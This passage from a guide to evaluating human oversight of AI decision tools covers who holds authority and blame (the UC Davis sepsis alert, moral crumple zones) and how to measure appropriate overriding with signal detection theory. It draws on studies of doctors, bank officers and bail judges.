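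But Abdu and colleagues argue that the debate's focus on ε drew attention away from other important choices, such as which counts should remain exact. The National Congress of American Indians asked the Bureau to keep state-level data for tribal areas exact, and the Bureau refused. In 2021 more than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked for the noisy figures from before the clean-up step, which outside experts needed to check the system. The Bureau first released such figures, for its demonstration data, in April 2023. Users had gained some influence over ε, but the Bureau still decided what it applied to and what outsiders could check.

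The study uses public documents and no interviews. Mulligan is also one of its four authors, so it demonstrates the model without testing it independently. It also doesn't show that outsiders had more power under the old method. That method's secrecy kept them out of most design decisions, and many treated the published figures as simply true. To some extent, the new method exposed a power that the Bureau's experts had always had.

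### Assistant, arbiter or manager

In an office or hospital, the people whose duties change are often the ones using the tool. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 such workers in the United States: six doctors, five bank staff, and five people in jobs such as restaurant-style crew work, recruiting and supply-chain analysis. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half at the workplace, where the worker demonstrated the tool. The researchers then compared the deployments using much the same four questions as in the last step of the map, and found three roles that a tool can play.

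An assistant supports a decision that the worker makes and answers for. The doctors' tools flagged possible problems on scans or suggested diagnoses, and judging these outputs was a normal part of a doctor's job. One radiologist wanted the software to warn when it might be unreliable, for example because of a scan's slice thickness.

When a tool acts as an arbiter, it makes the decision and the worker has to explain it. At the banks, an automated system approved or refused loans. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer could not explain why the system had approved one of two friends in very similar situations and refused the other. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways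 to add it.

A tool is in the position of a manager, directing the work, when the organisation expects staff to follow its output and justify any departure. At a multinational chain, a system assigned crew members to their stations, and somebody came in to check that they were following it. One crew member said they would comply for a while after a visit and then go back to what they preferred. A recruiting director described no such inspections, but the team treated the AI's recommendation as its starting point, so that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

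Evaluators could easily misclassify the recruiting tool. A written policy might well call it an assistant, because the director's team could reject its recommendation. In practice, anyone who disagreed with the tool had to make a case to colleagues, while agreeing took no effort.

Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for cases where workers remain answerable for outcomes that the tool now determines. They saw it most clearly at the banks. This asymmetry affects which remedies are likely to help. A doctor who makes the decision can use an explanation to check the output, but a banker who cannot change a refusal needs something to tell the customer, such as what would have to be different for the loan to go through. The banker may also need a way to send unusual cases back for review.

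The sample is small, but a more serious weakness is that the study cannot separate the effect of a tool's role from the effect of the industry, because all the doctors had assistants, all the bank staff had arbiters and everyone else had managers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they did not interview customers, patients, or the people who designed or chose the tools. All six health workers were doctors, which may also matter, because a nurse could find that the same kind of tool works much more like a manager. Evaluators should therefore ask the four questions of each deployment rather than infer a tool's role from its sector.

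### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is an older account of misplaced responsibility that begins with accidents. It compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by placing the blame for a failure on an operator who had limited control over it.

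One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of a crucial water level and inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and plant managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down, yet early headlines attributed the accident to human error.

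Official definitions of failure can also shift blame onto the operator. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. All 228 people on board died. The certificate covered the software but not how pilots and software worked together, so by its standard only the pilots could have failed. An evaluator should therefore ask who decided what counts as a malfunction.

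Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press reported it as a computer mistake. Investigators had already spent months on the accidents and found the manufacturer at fault by the time the public learned of them. Patients' reports of pain were also the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident, and that the operator's apparent ability to intervene also matters.

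Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents, and the experimental evidence is mixed. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that, after a morally bad outcome, people held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person, which fits Elish's argument. However, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier driving experiments with conflicting results. In one, people reduced the blame on the automated member of a driving team when both drivers had made mistakes. In another, they blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

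An evaluator can observe accountability-authority asymmetry during normal operation, but can observe a moral crumple zone only after something goes wrong. The entry for who bears the consequences is therefore partly a forecast, which evaluators can base on past incident reports, disciplinary records and the vendor's contract. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives an example of what to look for. A medical chatbot recommends medicines that the patient should not have, and the nurse whose job now includes catching its errors gets the blame.

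### A full map: the sepsis alert at UC Davis

An alert at UC Davis Medical Center flagged one of oncology nurse Melissa Beebe's patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarised a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, Beebe said that hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol once the alert appeared. She would have needed a doctor's approval to override it, and could have faced discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood despite the risk of infection and the added cost to him, and the test was negative.

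The hospital gave the newspaper a different account, saying that the algorithm was a starting point and that the blood test was recommended but not required. It said a nurse who felt strongly that the protocol made no sense for a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. It also said nurses would not face discipline for an override unless it was "blatantly against standards of care".

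The table below sets out both versions, together with the evidence that could settle each point.

| Question | The hospital's stated policy | The nurse's account | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the possibility of sepsis? | The algorithm, as a starting point for clinical assessment | The algorithm, against her own assessment | Compare the times of alerts with earlier notes by nurses and doctors |
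| Who issues the decision to draw blood? | Doctors and nurses, with the protocol as a recommendation | The protocol, as soon as the alert appears | Count how often a blood test follows an alert that the nurse doubted |
| Who may override it? | The nurse, who should also contact the doctor | Only a doctor | Ask what nurses do when the doctor disagrees or cannot be reached |
| Who must justify a departure? | The nurse contacts the doctor; the required reasons are not specified | The nurse, who must obtain approval | Watch or reconstruct several of these conversations |
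| Who bears the consequences of following a false alert? | Not specified | The patient, through infection risk and cost; the nurse, through moral distress | Review complications, charges and nurses' reports |
| Who bears the consequences of a wrong override? | The nurse, if the departure was blatant | The nurse, who may face discipline; the patient could also go untreated | Review disciplinary files and ask nurses what they expect |
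| Does the nurse know why the alert appeared? | Not specified | No | Look at what the screen displays |
| Does the nurse have time to challenge it? | Not specified | Not specified | Measure how long it takes to reach a doctor |

The two versions may be closer than they appear. The hospital asks a doubtful nurse to contact the doctor, and Beebe describes needing the doctor's approval, which on a busy ward could be the same phone call. The versions differ only when the doctor disagrees or doesn't answer, and the hospital's statement covers neither situation. The hospital told the newspaper that "ultimate decision-making authority resides with the human physicians and nurses," but did not say what happens when a physician and a nurse disagree.

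The rule on discipline is just as open to interpretation. A nurse must guess whether someone will later consider an override a blatant breach of standards. If the hospital's own protocol counts as the standard of care, skipping the test might be one. A nurse who expects punishment has the same reason to follow the alert whether or not the hospital has ever punished anyone for overriding it. Under Lee and colleagues' definitions, the tool is an assistant in the hospital's account and a manager in Beebe's.

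The algorithm flagged a patient as possibly septic, and a hospital rule connected that flag to a blood test. Mapping the handoffs also brings in people whom neither version mentions, including whoever wrote that rule and whoever set the alert threshold. A more accurate algorithm would produce fewer false alarms but would not change the nurse's authority. A paper checklist with the same rule attached could put her in a similar position.

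This doesn't show that Beebe should have skipped the test. Sepsis can kill quickly, leukaemia often leaves patients more vulnerable to infection, and a hospital may reasonably accept many negative tests to catch one case. A single negative result doesn't show whether the hospital has struck the right balance. Beebe is also not a neutral witness. She sits on a professional committee of her union, and National Nurses United (2024) campaigns for nurses' right to override AI without the threat of discipline. She told the union's magazine that everyone on her unit knew the sepsis warnings were unhelpful, and that she had sent patients to intensive care without the system ever raising an alarm. If her colleagues agree, their shared opinion of the tool has not given any of them more power to challenge it.

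Some evidence suggests that her position is common. In a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those nurses, 17 percent could override the algorithm themselves, 34 percent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 percent could not override it at all. The union has a stake in the result. Nurses may also be mistaken about their own hospital's rules, but an evaluator needs to find those mistakes too.

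Each tool on a ward needs its own map of who does what and who has the last word. In 2023 UC Davis also introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that continuously tracked vital signs, in an oncology unit. Scientific American reports that it often produced alerts that nurses found hard to interpret. A clear right to override an alert would be of little use to a nurse who cannot tell what it means.

At UC Davis, an evaluator could resolve much of the disagreement from records and a few dozen short interviews. Suppose the records contain no case of discipline for overriding the sepsis alert, but most nurses expect to be disciplined for it. The hospital's statement would then be accurate, but nurses would still be doing blood draws they thought unnecessary. Publishing the policy again would probably change little. Managers might do better to show nurses what happened to colleagues who overrode the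 alert, including one who was wrong.

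## Measuring whether people follow the tool when they should

The override rate is the easiest figure to take from a tool's logs, but it is nearly useless by itself because it doesn't show how many of the overridden outputs were wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the staff of a hospital ward override 92 of its outputs, 50 of which were wrong. Suppose also that overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always creates an error. The ward then ends with 92 errors, 50 that the staff missed and 42 that they introduced. If they had overridden 92 outputs at random, the override rate would still have been 9.2 percent, but on average they would have corrected 9 wrong outputs, spoiled 83 right ones and ended with 174 errors.

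Acceptance rates have the same weakness. The differences between dialysis clinics, for example, cannot show by themselves which clinics use their tool well.

An evaluator needs two rates instead. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that people override, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that they override. A low H means over-reliance, and a high F means under-reliance. The imaginary bank officers who overrode 20 of 100 recommendations at random had an H and an F of 20 percent each. Those who chose their 12 overrides well had an H of 80 percent and an F of 4 percent.

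### Skill and reluctance

H and F tend to rise together, because people who override more outputs usually override more of both the wrong ones and the right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish signal from noise, separates a person's skill at doing so from their willingness to act. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people overseeing AI, who have to detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

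The theory supposes that each output leaves the user with some degree of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some right ones look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The user overrides whenever the doubt passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the user's behaviour:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The number d' ("d-prime") measures how well the user tells right outputs from wrong ones. It is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average doubt that wrong outputs cause and the average for right outputs. A user who overrides at random has a d' of zero. The number c measures reluctance to override. When c is zero, the user overrides once doubt passes the midpoint between the two averages. A higher c means the user needs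 more doubt before overriding.

The ward described above is ward B in this table. Ward A has the same tool and the same 1,000 cases.

| | Ward A | Ward B | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, of 100 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Right outputs overridden, of 900 | 180 | 42 | 0 |
| Override rate | 26% | 9.2% | 0% |
| H | 80% | 50% | – |
| F | 20% | 4.7% | – |
| d' | 1.68 | 1.68 | – |
| c | 0 | 0.84 | – |
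| Errors at the end | 200 | 92 | 100 |

The two wards are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong. Ward A catches more of the tool's errors, so an evaluator who measured only H would prefer it, but it ends with twice as many errors as the tool would have made alone. Right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so even a modest F turns many of them into errors. If both kinds of mistake count equally, overriding reduces errors only when H/F exceeds the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones, which is 9 here. H/F is 4 in ward A and 10.7 in ward B.

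The two mistakes often do unequal harm, though. Ward A misses 30 fewer tool errors than ward B but makes 138 more needless overrides, so it is preferable only if a missed tool error does more than 4.6 times as much harm as a needless override. Which mistake is worse can depend on the tool's output. Following a false sepsis alert leads to an unnecessary blood test, while overriding a true one may leave a dying patient untreated. When the tool gives no alert, the worse mistake is to accept that result for a patient who has sepsis. An evaluator should therefore calculate H and F separately for each kind of output.

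*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the threshold that produces the best results. The threshold depends on how common errors are and how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and a missed error is as bad as a needless override. A ward with a d' of 1.68 would then do best to override about 32 of the wrong outputs and 14 of the right ones. That would leave 82 errors (68 missed errors and 14 needless overrides), only 18 fewer than the tool makes alone. To remove many more, the staff would have to get better at spotting errors. Ward A's threshold would be ideal if a missed error were nine times as bad as a needless override.

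### How the workplace can change each number

Rewards and penalties can change c while d' stays the same. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) follows signal detection theory in separating the ability to detect a signal (d') from the tendency to favour one response (c). Payoffs determine the best c. The nurses in ward B may recognise as many wrong outputs as those in ward A, but their c could be higher because they need a doctor's approval to override the tool, their manager complains about delays, or their colleagues never override anything.

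The workplace can also reduce d'. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poor interfaces, too little time, and lapses in attention, motivation and training among the reasons people fail to notice problems. A quota that leaves an officer no time to open the file will therefore make the officer worse at telling right scores from wrong ones, while a quota that merely makes overrides inconvenient may only make the officer more reluctant to override.

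An evaluator can distinguish between users who miss an error and users who notice it but don't act by recording what they think before recording what they do. Suppose staff privately mark 80 of 100 wrong outputs as probably wrong but override only 50. They have noticed 30 errors without acting on them, and the evaluator should look for the reason in rank, incentives or norms. If they mark only 50, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the time available or their training. But people may not be candid if their manager can see the answers.

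The formulas for both numbers assume that doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. If it doesn't, a change in reluctance can look like a change in skill. Pooling people with different thresholds also makes them look less skilled than they are. A group drawn half from ward A and half from ward B would have a d' of 1.54, although everyone in it has a d' of 1.68. Someone who catches every error has an H of 100 percent, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction that adds one half to each count, so that catching ten errors out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95 percent.

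### An ear-disease tool with its own errors

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested how doctors use a real tool on cases with known answers. Three professors of otology, five senior residents and five junior residents sorted 100 eardrum images into chronic otitis media (a hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind it) or neither. Three months later they saw the same images in a new order, with the tool's diagnosis. The tool alone was right on 95 of the 100.

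In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the tool's. Doctors accepted the tool's diagnosis in 395 of those cases and were right in 96 percent of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 32 percent of them.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Initial diagnosis differed from the tool's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
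| Accepted the tool's diagnosis | 50 (66%) | 157 (84%) | 188 (80%) |
| Right after accepting | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Right after rejecting | 11 of 26 (42%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| Accuracy with the tool | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

Much of the 96 percent is due to the tool's own accuracy, since the doctors would have been right about 89 percent of the time if they had accepted all 499 recommendations. The professors had better grounds than the junior residents for rejecting the tool, so their lower acceptance rate need not reflect pride. The tool was wrong in at least 13 of the professors' 76 disagreements with it (17 percent) and in at most 25 of the junior residents' 236 (11 percent).

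Yi and colleagues don't report H or F, but both can be estimated from their counts. The tool misdiagnosed five images and 13 doctors took part, so there were 65 wrong outputs and 1,235 right ones. The doctors must have overridden between 40 and 49 of the wrong outputs and about 100 of the right ones. That puts H between 62 and 75 percent, F at about 8 percent and d' between 1.7 and 2.1, so the doctors were at least as good as the two imaginary wards at telling right outputs from wrong. They still made 129 errors, while following the tool every time would have led to 65. Because right outputs outnumbered wrong ones by 19 to 1, overriding would have reduced errors only if H had been more than 19 times F, and it was less than ten times F.

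About a third of the needless overrides came from doctors whose own first diagnosis had matched the tool's. Yi and colleagues attribute these overrides to doctors' inconsistency between sessions, so F here reflects some inconsistency as well as distrust of the tool. In a few cases, doctors overrode a wrong output with another wrong diagnosis, which could not happen in the two-ward example.

Every doctor worked first without the tool and then with it, so some of the improvement may come from practice or memory. The researchers left out completely normal ears and used only images on which two specialists had agreed, which probably removed hard cases. The doctors saw a still picture with no patient or medical history, and typically spent three seconds on it. Mistakes would harm nobody, and no doctor needed permission to disagree with the tool. The study is therefore useful for judging skill,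 but it provides little evidence about how rank or incentives would affect the same doctors in a clinic.

### Planted unsafe advice in intensive care

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a setting closer to a working ward. In a simulation suite in London, 38 intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, for 228 trials in all. The patient was a mannequin, the monitors worked and a researcher played the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it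 automatically.

The doctors stopped 83 percent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the 152 safe ones. If unsafe recommendations count as wrong and safe ones as right, d' is about 1.5 and c is −0.2. The negative c means the doctors were somewhat inclined to intervene.

The paper's summary reports a 92 percent rejection rate for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the treatment. Asking for help is a sensible way to challenge the tool and would probably have prevented the harm. However, the 29 percent rate for safe advice counts only doctors who stopped the treatment, even though doctors also asked for help in 36 percent of safe trials. An evaluator who counts requests for help as successes when the tool is wrong should also count them as a drawback when it is right.

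Junior and senior doctors did not differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe advice, but juniors asked for a second opinion more often (70 percent against 28 percent). In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to accepting it.

Eye-tracking worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe but did not look more at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They may have noticed an odd dose without investigating where it came from, and noticing odd doses would not help much with an error that looked ordinary.

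The simulation had no time pressure or competing patients, and each doctor made only one decision per patient. The task was also slightly artificial, because doctors in intensive care usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose. A more basic problem is that nobody knows the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis. A doctor who stopped a safe recommendation may have preferred another reasonable treatment, so the 29 percent figure probably overstates how often these doctors would make a good decision worse.

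### Designing a planted-error test

The errors should resemble the ones the tool actually makes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The intensive-care doctors did far better, probably in part because an extreme dose is easier to notice than a plausible but wrong rating.

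The tool's error rate also matters. A third of the recommendations in the intensive-care simulation were unsafe, and it makes sense to be suspicious of a tool that is wrong that often. If the same doctors kept their H and F with a tool that was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, they would miss 17 errors and reject 261 correct outputs. They might well challenge the tool less often once they saw how accurate it was, but then H would fall along with F. Measurements of c from a test with many errors are therefore a poor guide to routine use, though d' should carry over somewhat better.

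The bank's pass marks have a similar flaw. Officers could just meet them by accepting three of the ten wrong scores and overriding six of the thirty right ones, for an H of 70 percent and an F of 20 percent. If the tool is right nine times in ten, officers with those rates would make 210 errors per 1,000 applications, compared with the tool's 100. To make fewer errors than the tool with the same H, they would have to override fewer than 8 percent of the right scores, or no more than two of the thirty. The bank may still accept more overrides if a bad loan costs much more than a lost customer, but it should decide that before the test.

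Ten planted errors are also too few to judge one person. An officer who catches seven of them might have a true H from about 40 to 89 percent. Pooling results from many officers gives a more precise estimate, but it still depends on how hard those ten cases are.

Some trials plant errors but report only an overall score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered checking its output. Doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning when three of the six recommendations contained planted errors, compared with 85 percent when none did. About 70 percent of the doctors chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.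 The trial shows that planted errors lowered scores even among doctors trained to check AI output, but it does not show how many errors they caught.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 72 doctors with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how other AI models rated each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. An overall score cannot show whether the traffic light helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones or just made them trust the model less, so evaluators should report H and F separately.

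### Whether the person and the tool together do better than either alone

Overriding a good tool can make results worse, as in ward A, so an evaluator should measure the tool alone, the person alone and the person with the tool. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured all three, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23).

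People and AI together did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which an AI was right 73 percent of the time on two tasks. When classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

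Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, most of the models tested were probably older than those on sale in late 2026.

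Studies of particular tasks show the same pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. The median scores were 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. In the earlier experiments reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, people with AI help never did better than the AI alone.

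Stronger models may make this harder to change. Suppose ward B gets a tool that is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and its H and F stay the same. The staff will catch 5 of the 10 wrong outputs but wrongly override 46 of the right ones, so the ward will end with 51 errors, compared with 10 if they had always followed the tool. To avoid adding errors, a person checking such a tool has to override very rarely or very accurately. An organisation may still have reasons other than accuracy to keep a person in charge, such as being able to hold somebody responsible.

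The person's knowledge can still be valuable when the AI is good. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right, and rejected it in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. If overriding wrong advice counts as a hit, H was 80 percent and F was 66 percent, which gives a d' of only about 0.4. The paper instead counts following good advice as the hit, so its c has the opposite sign. These rates cover only disagreements, so they are not directly comparable with the rates for the two wards.

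The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the person had answered without seeing the AI's advice and a second person had settled any disagreement between the two. Accuracy would have been 4.45 percentage points higher on average than when people saw the AI's advice. The second person would be needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. A separate analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses also found that combining human and AI judgements beat either alone, because the two make different errors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. The poor results of human-AI pairs may therefore arise because people are bad at deciding when to defer to the AI, and do not prove that people have nothing to add.

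One reason may be that they seldom find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. In those conditions, people working with AI tended to do slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone (g = 0.12), and in the other conditions slightly worse (g = −0.17). The evidence is tentative, since neither figure is clearly different from zero and no study directly compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't. It is still a reason to ask whether staff ever learn how their overrides turned out.

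### When nobody sees the result of the other choice

Often staff cannot learn this, and neither can the evaluator, because a log records what happened after the option somebody chose and nothing about the option they turned down. At the bank, only an approved loan can be repaid or go bad:

| The tool recommends | The officer decides to | Can the bank learn whether the tool was right? |
|---|---|---|
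| Approve | Approve | Yes, eventually |
| Approve | Decline (override) | No |
| Decline | Approve (override) | Yes, eventually |
| Decline | Decline | No |

The bank therefore cannot count all the wrong outputs, which it needs to do to calculate H. It cannot reliably estimate that count from the overrides whose results it can see, because the officers presumably picked the most promising applicants. Suppose they approve 50 applicants whom the tool would have declined, and 45 repay. The tool was too harsh on those 45, but the bank cannot conclude that nine in ten of all the tool's refusals were mistakes. Bail decisions have the same gap, since a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never sees whether that person would have returned to court.

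In medicine, treatment can hide whether an alert was right. A patient who recovers after a sepsis alert and antibiotics may have had sepsis, or may never have had it. The nurse at UC Davis learned that the alert was false only because she followed it and drew the blood. If she had overridden it and the patient had stayed well, the log would have contained an override and no test result.

One remedy is to have experts review a random sample of cases without seeing what the tool recommended or what the staff decided. The sample must include outputs that staff followed, because those contain the errors they missed. It may also have to be large. In ward B, 50 of the 908 followed outputs were wrong, so a random sample of 200 followed outputs would contain only about 11 errors. Expert review works less well where experts disagree. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors prescribed widely different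 doses when given identical information about a patient.

Another remedy is to decide some cases at random. The bank could approve a small random share of the applications that the officer would decline, including some that the tool would approve and some that it would also decline, and accept the losses in order to learn whether the applicants repay. That may be reasonable for small loans, but a hospital could not withhold treatment at random from patients who probably have sepsis.

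If neither remedy is possible, an evaluator can report the range of results consistent with the known cases, as can be done for H with the counts from the ear-disease study. The range may be too wide to be very useful. If the bank never learns the right answer for 300 of its 1,000 applications, the tool's highest and lowest possible accuracy will be 30 percentage points apart.

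## Finding out what following and overriding cost the user

H, F and c can show that staff are reluctant to override a tool, but not why. One possible reason is that overriding has worse consequences for them than following does. An evaluator needs to know how each choice affects the person making it, which may have little to do with how it affects the organisation or its customers.

### The cost table

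The evaluator fills in a two-by-two table for each kind of user. Each box lists the personal consequences of following or overriding when the outcome is good or bad, including blame, time, pay and legal exposure. For an officer at the imaginary bank, it might look like this:

| | The decision turns out well | The decision turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| The officer follows the score | No extra work, and the file counts towards the quota | Two hours explaining the file, with the score to share the blame |
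| The officer overrides the score | Twenty minutes of written justification and no reward for being right | Twelve hours of justification and review, a note on the officer's record and perhaps a smaller bonus |

Legal exposure is missing here because a customer would sue the bank, not the officer. For a doctor it might be the largest entry.

Staff can describe most of these consequences if the evaluator asks what happened the last time somebody followed or overrode the tool. The evaluator can then check their answers against pay rules, review files and disciplinary records. When staff beliefs and the records disagree, the beliefs are the better guide to behaviour. For example, a nurse at UC Davis expects discipline that the hospital says it would not impose.

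Putting rough numbers in the boxes gives a prediction. Let FG and FB be the officer's costs of following when the outcome is good and bad, and OG and OB the same costs for overriding. If the officer thinks the score is wrong with probability p, following costs (1 − p) × FG + p × FB on average, and overriding costs p × OG + (1 − p) × OB. As long as FB is larger than OG, overriding is cheaper when

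p > (OB − FG) / (OB − FG + FB − OG)

If we count only the hours in the table, FG is 0, FB is 2, OG is one third and OB is 12. The officer should then override only when at least 88 percent sure the score is wrong. If explaining a bad override took no longer than explaining a bad score, OB would be 2 and the threshold would fall to about 55 percent. If getting the manager's signature took three hours, even a correct override would take longer than following a wrong score, so the officer would follow the score even when certain it was wrong.

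These figures assume that everybody eventually learns how a case turned out, but nobody learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. When the tool recommends declining, nobody can ever show that following it was a mistake, so FB is zero and the officer never gains by overriding. When the tool recommends approving, a needless override only takes the officer twenty minutes of paperwork, and the threshold drops to 17 percent. The same officer would look stubborn when the tool recommends approving and docile when it recommends declining, which is another reason to calculate H and F separately for each kind of output.

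Few officers do this arithmetic, and many will override for an applicant's sake even when it makes things harder for themselves. An hour of paperwork isn't really comparable to an hour of humiliation either. The table is most useful for predicting whether people will lean towards following or overriding the tool, and the evaluator can test the prediction by comparing groups that face different consequences for each choice.

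### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky's bail law allowed such a comparison with real judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the change to separate a prediction of risk from a recommendation about what to do, although the two usually come together.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer scored the defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal history. The score predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. The officer then phoned a judge to describe the case, and could also say whether the risk level was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

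From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended lenient bail (Albright's term for release without money bail) for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The state was asking for a large change, since 90 percent of cases qualified for lenient bail and judges had been granting it in only 32 percent.

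Albright's model of the judge is a cost table in which the only cost is damage to reputation. If a judge grants lenient bail and the defendant commits a crime, the decision looks like a mistake. If the judge sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether that was necessary. The judge requires money when

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

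Suppose a judge puts the cost of misconduct after lenient bail at 100 and the cost of detaining somebody at 20, and half of the defendants who must post money cannot. The judge will then require money whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10 percent. If a recommendation from the legislature shifts some of the blame away from the judge and cuts the cost of misconduct to 60, the cut-off rises to about 17 percent. Defendants whose risk is between 10 and 17 percent now go free, although the judge's opinion of their risk hasn't changed.

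If recommendations work only by informing judges, the new law should have had little effect, because judges could already hear the risk levels. If recommendations make a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

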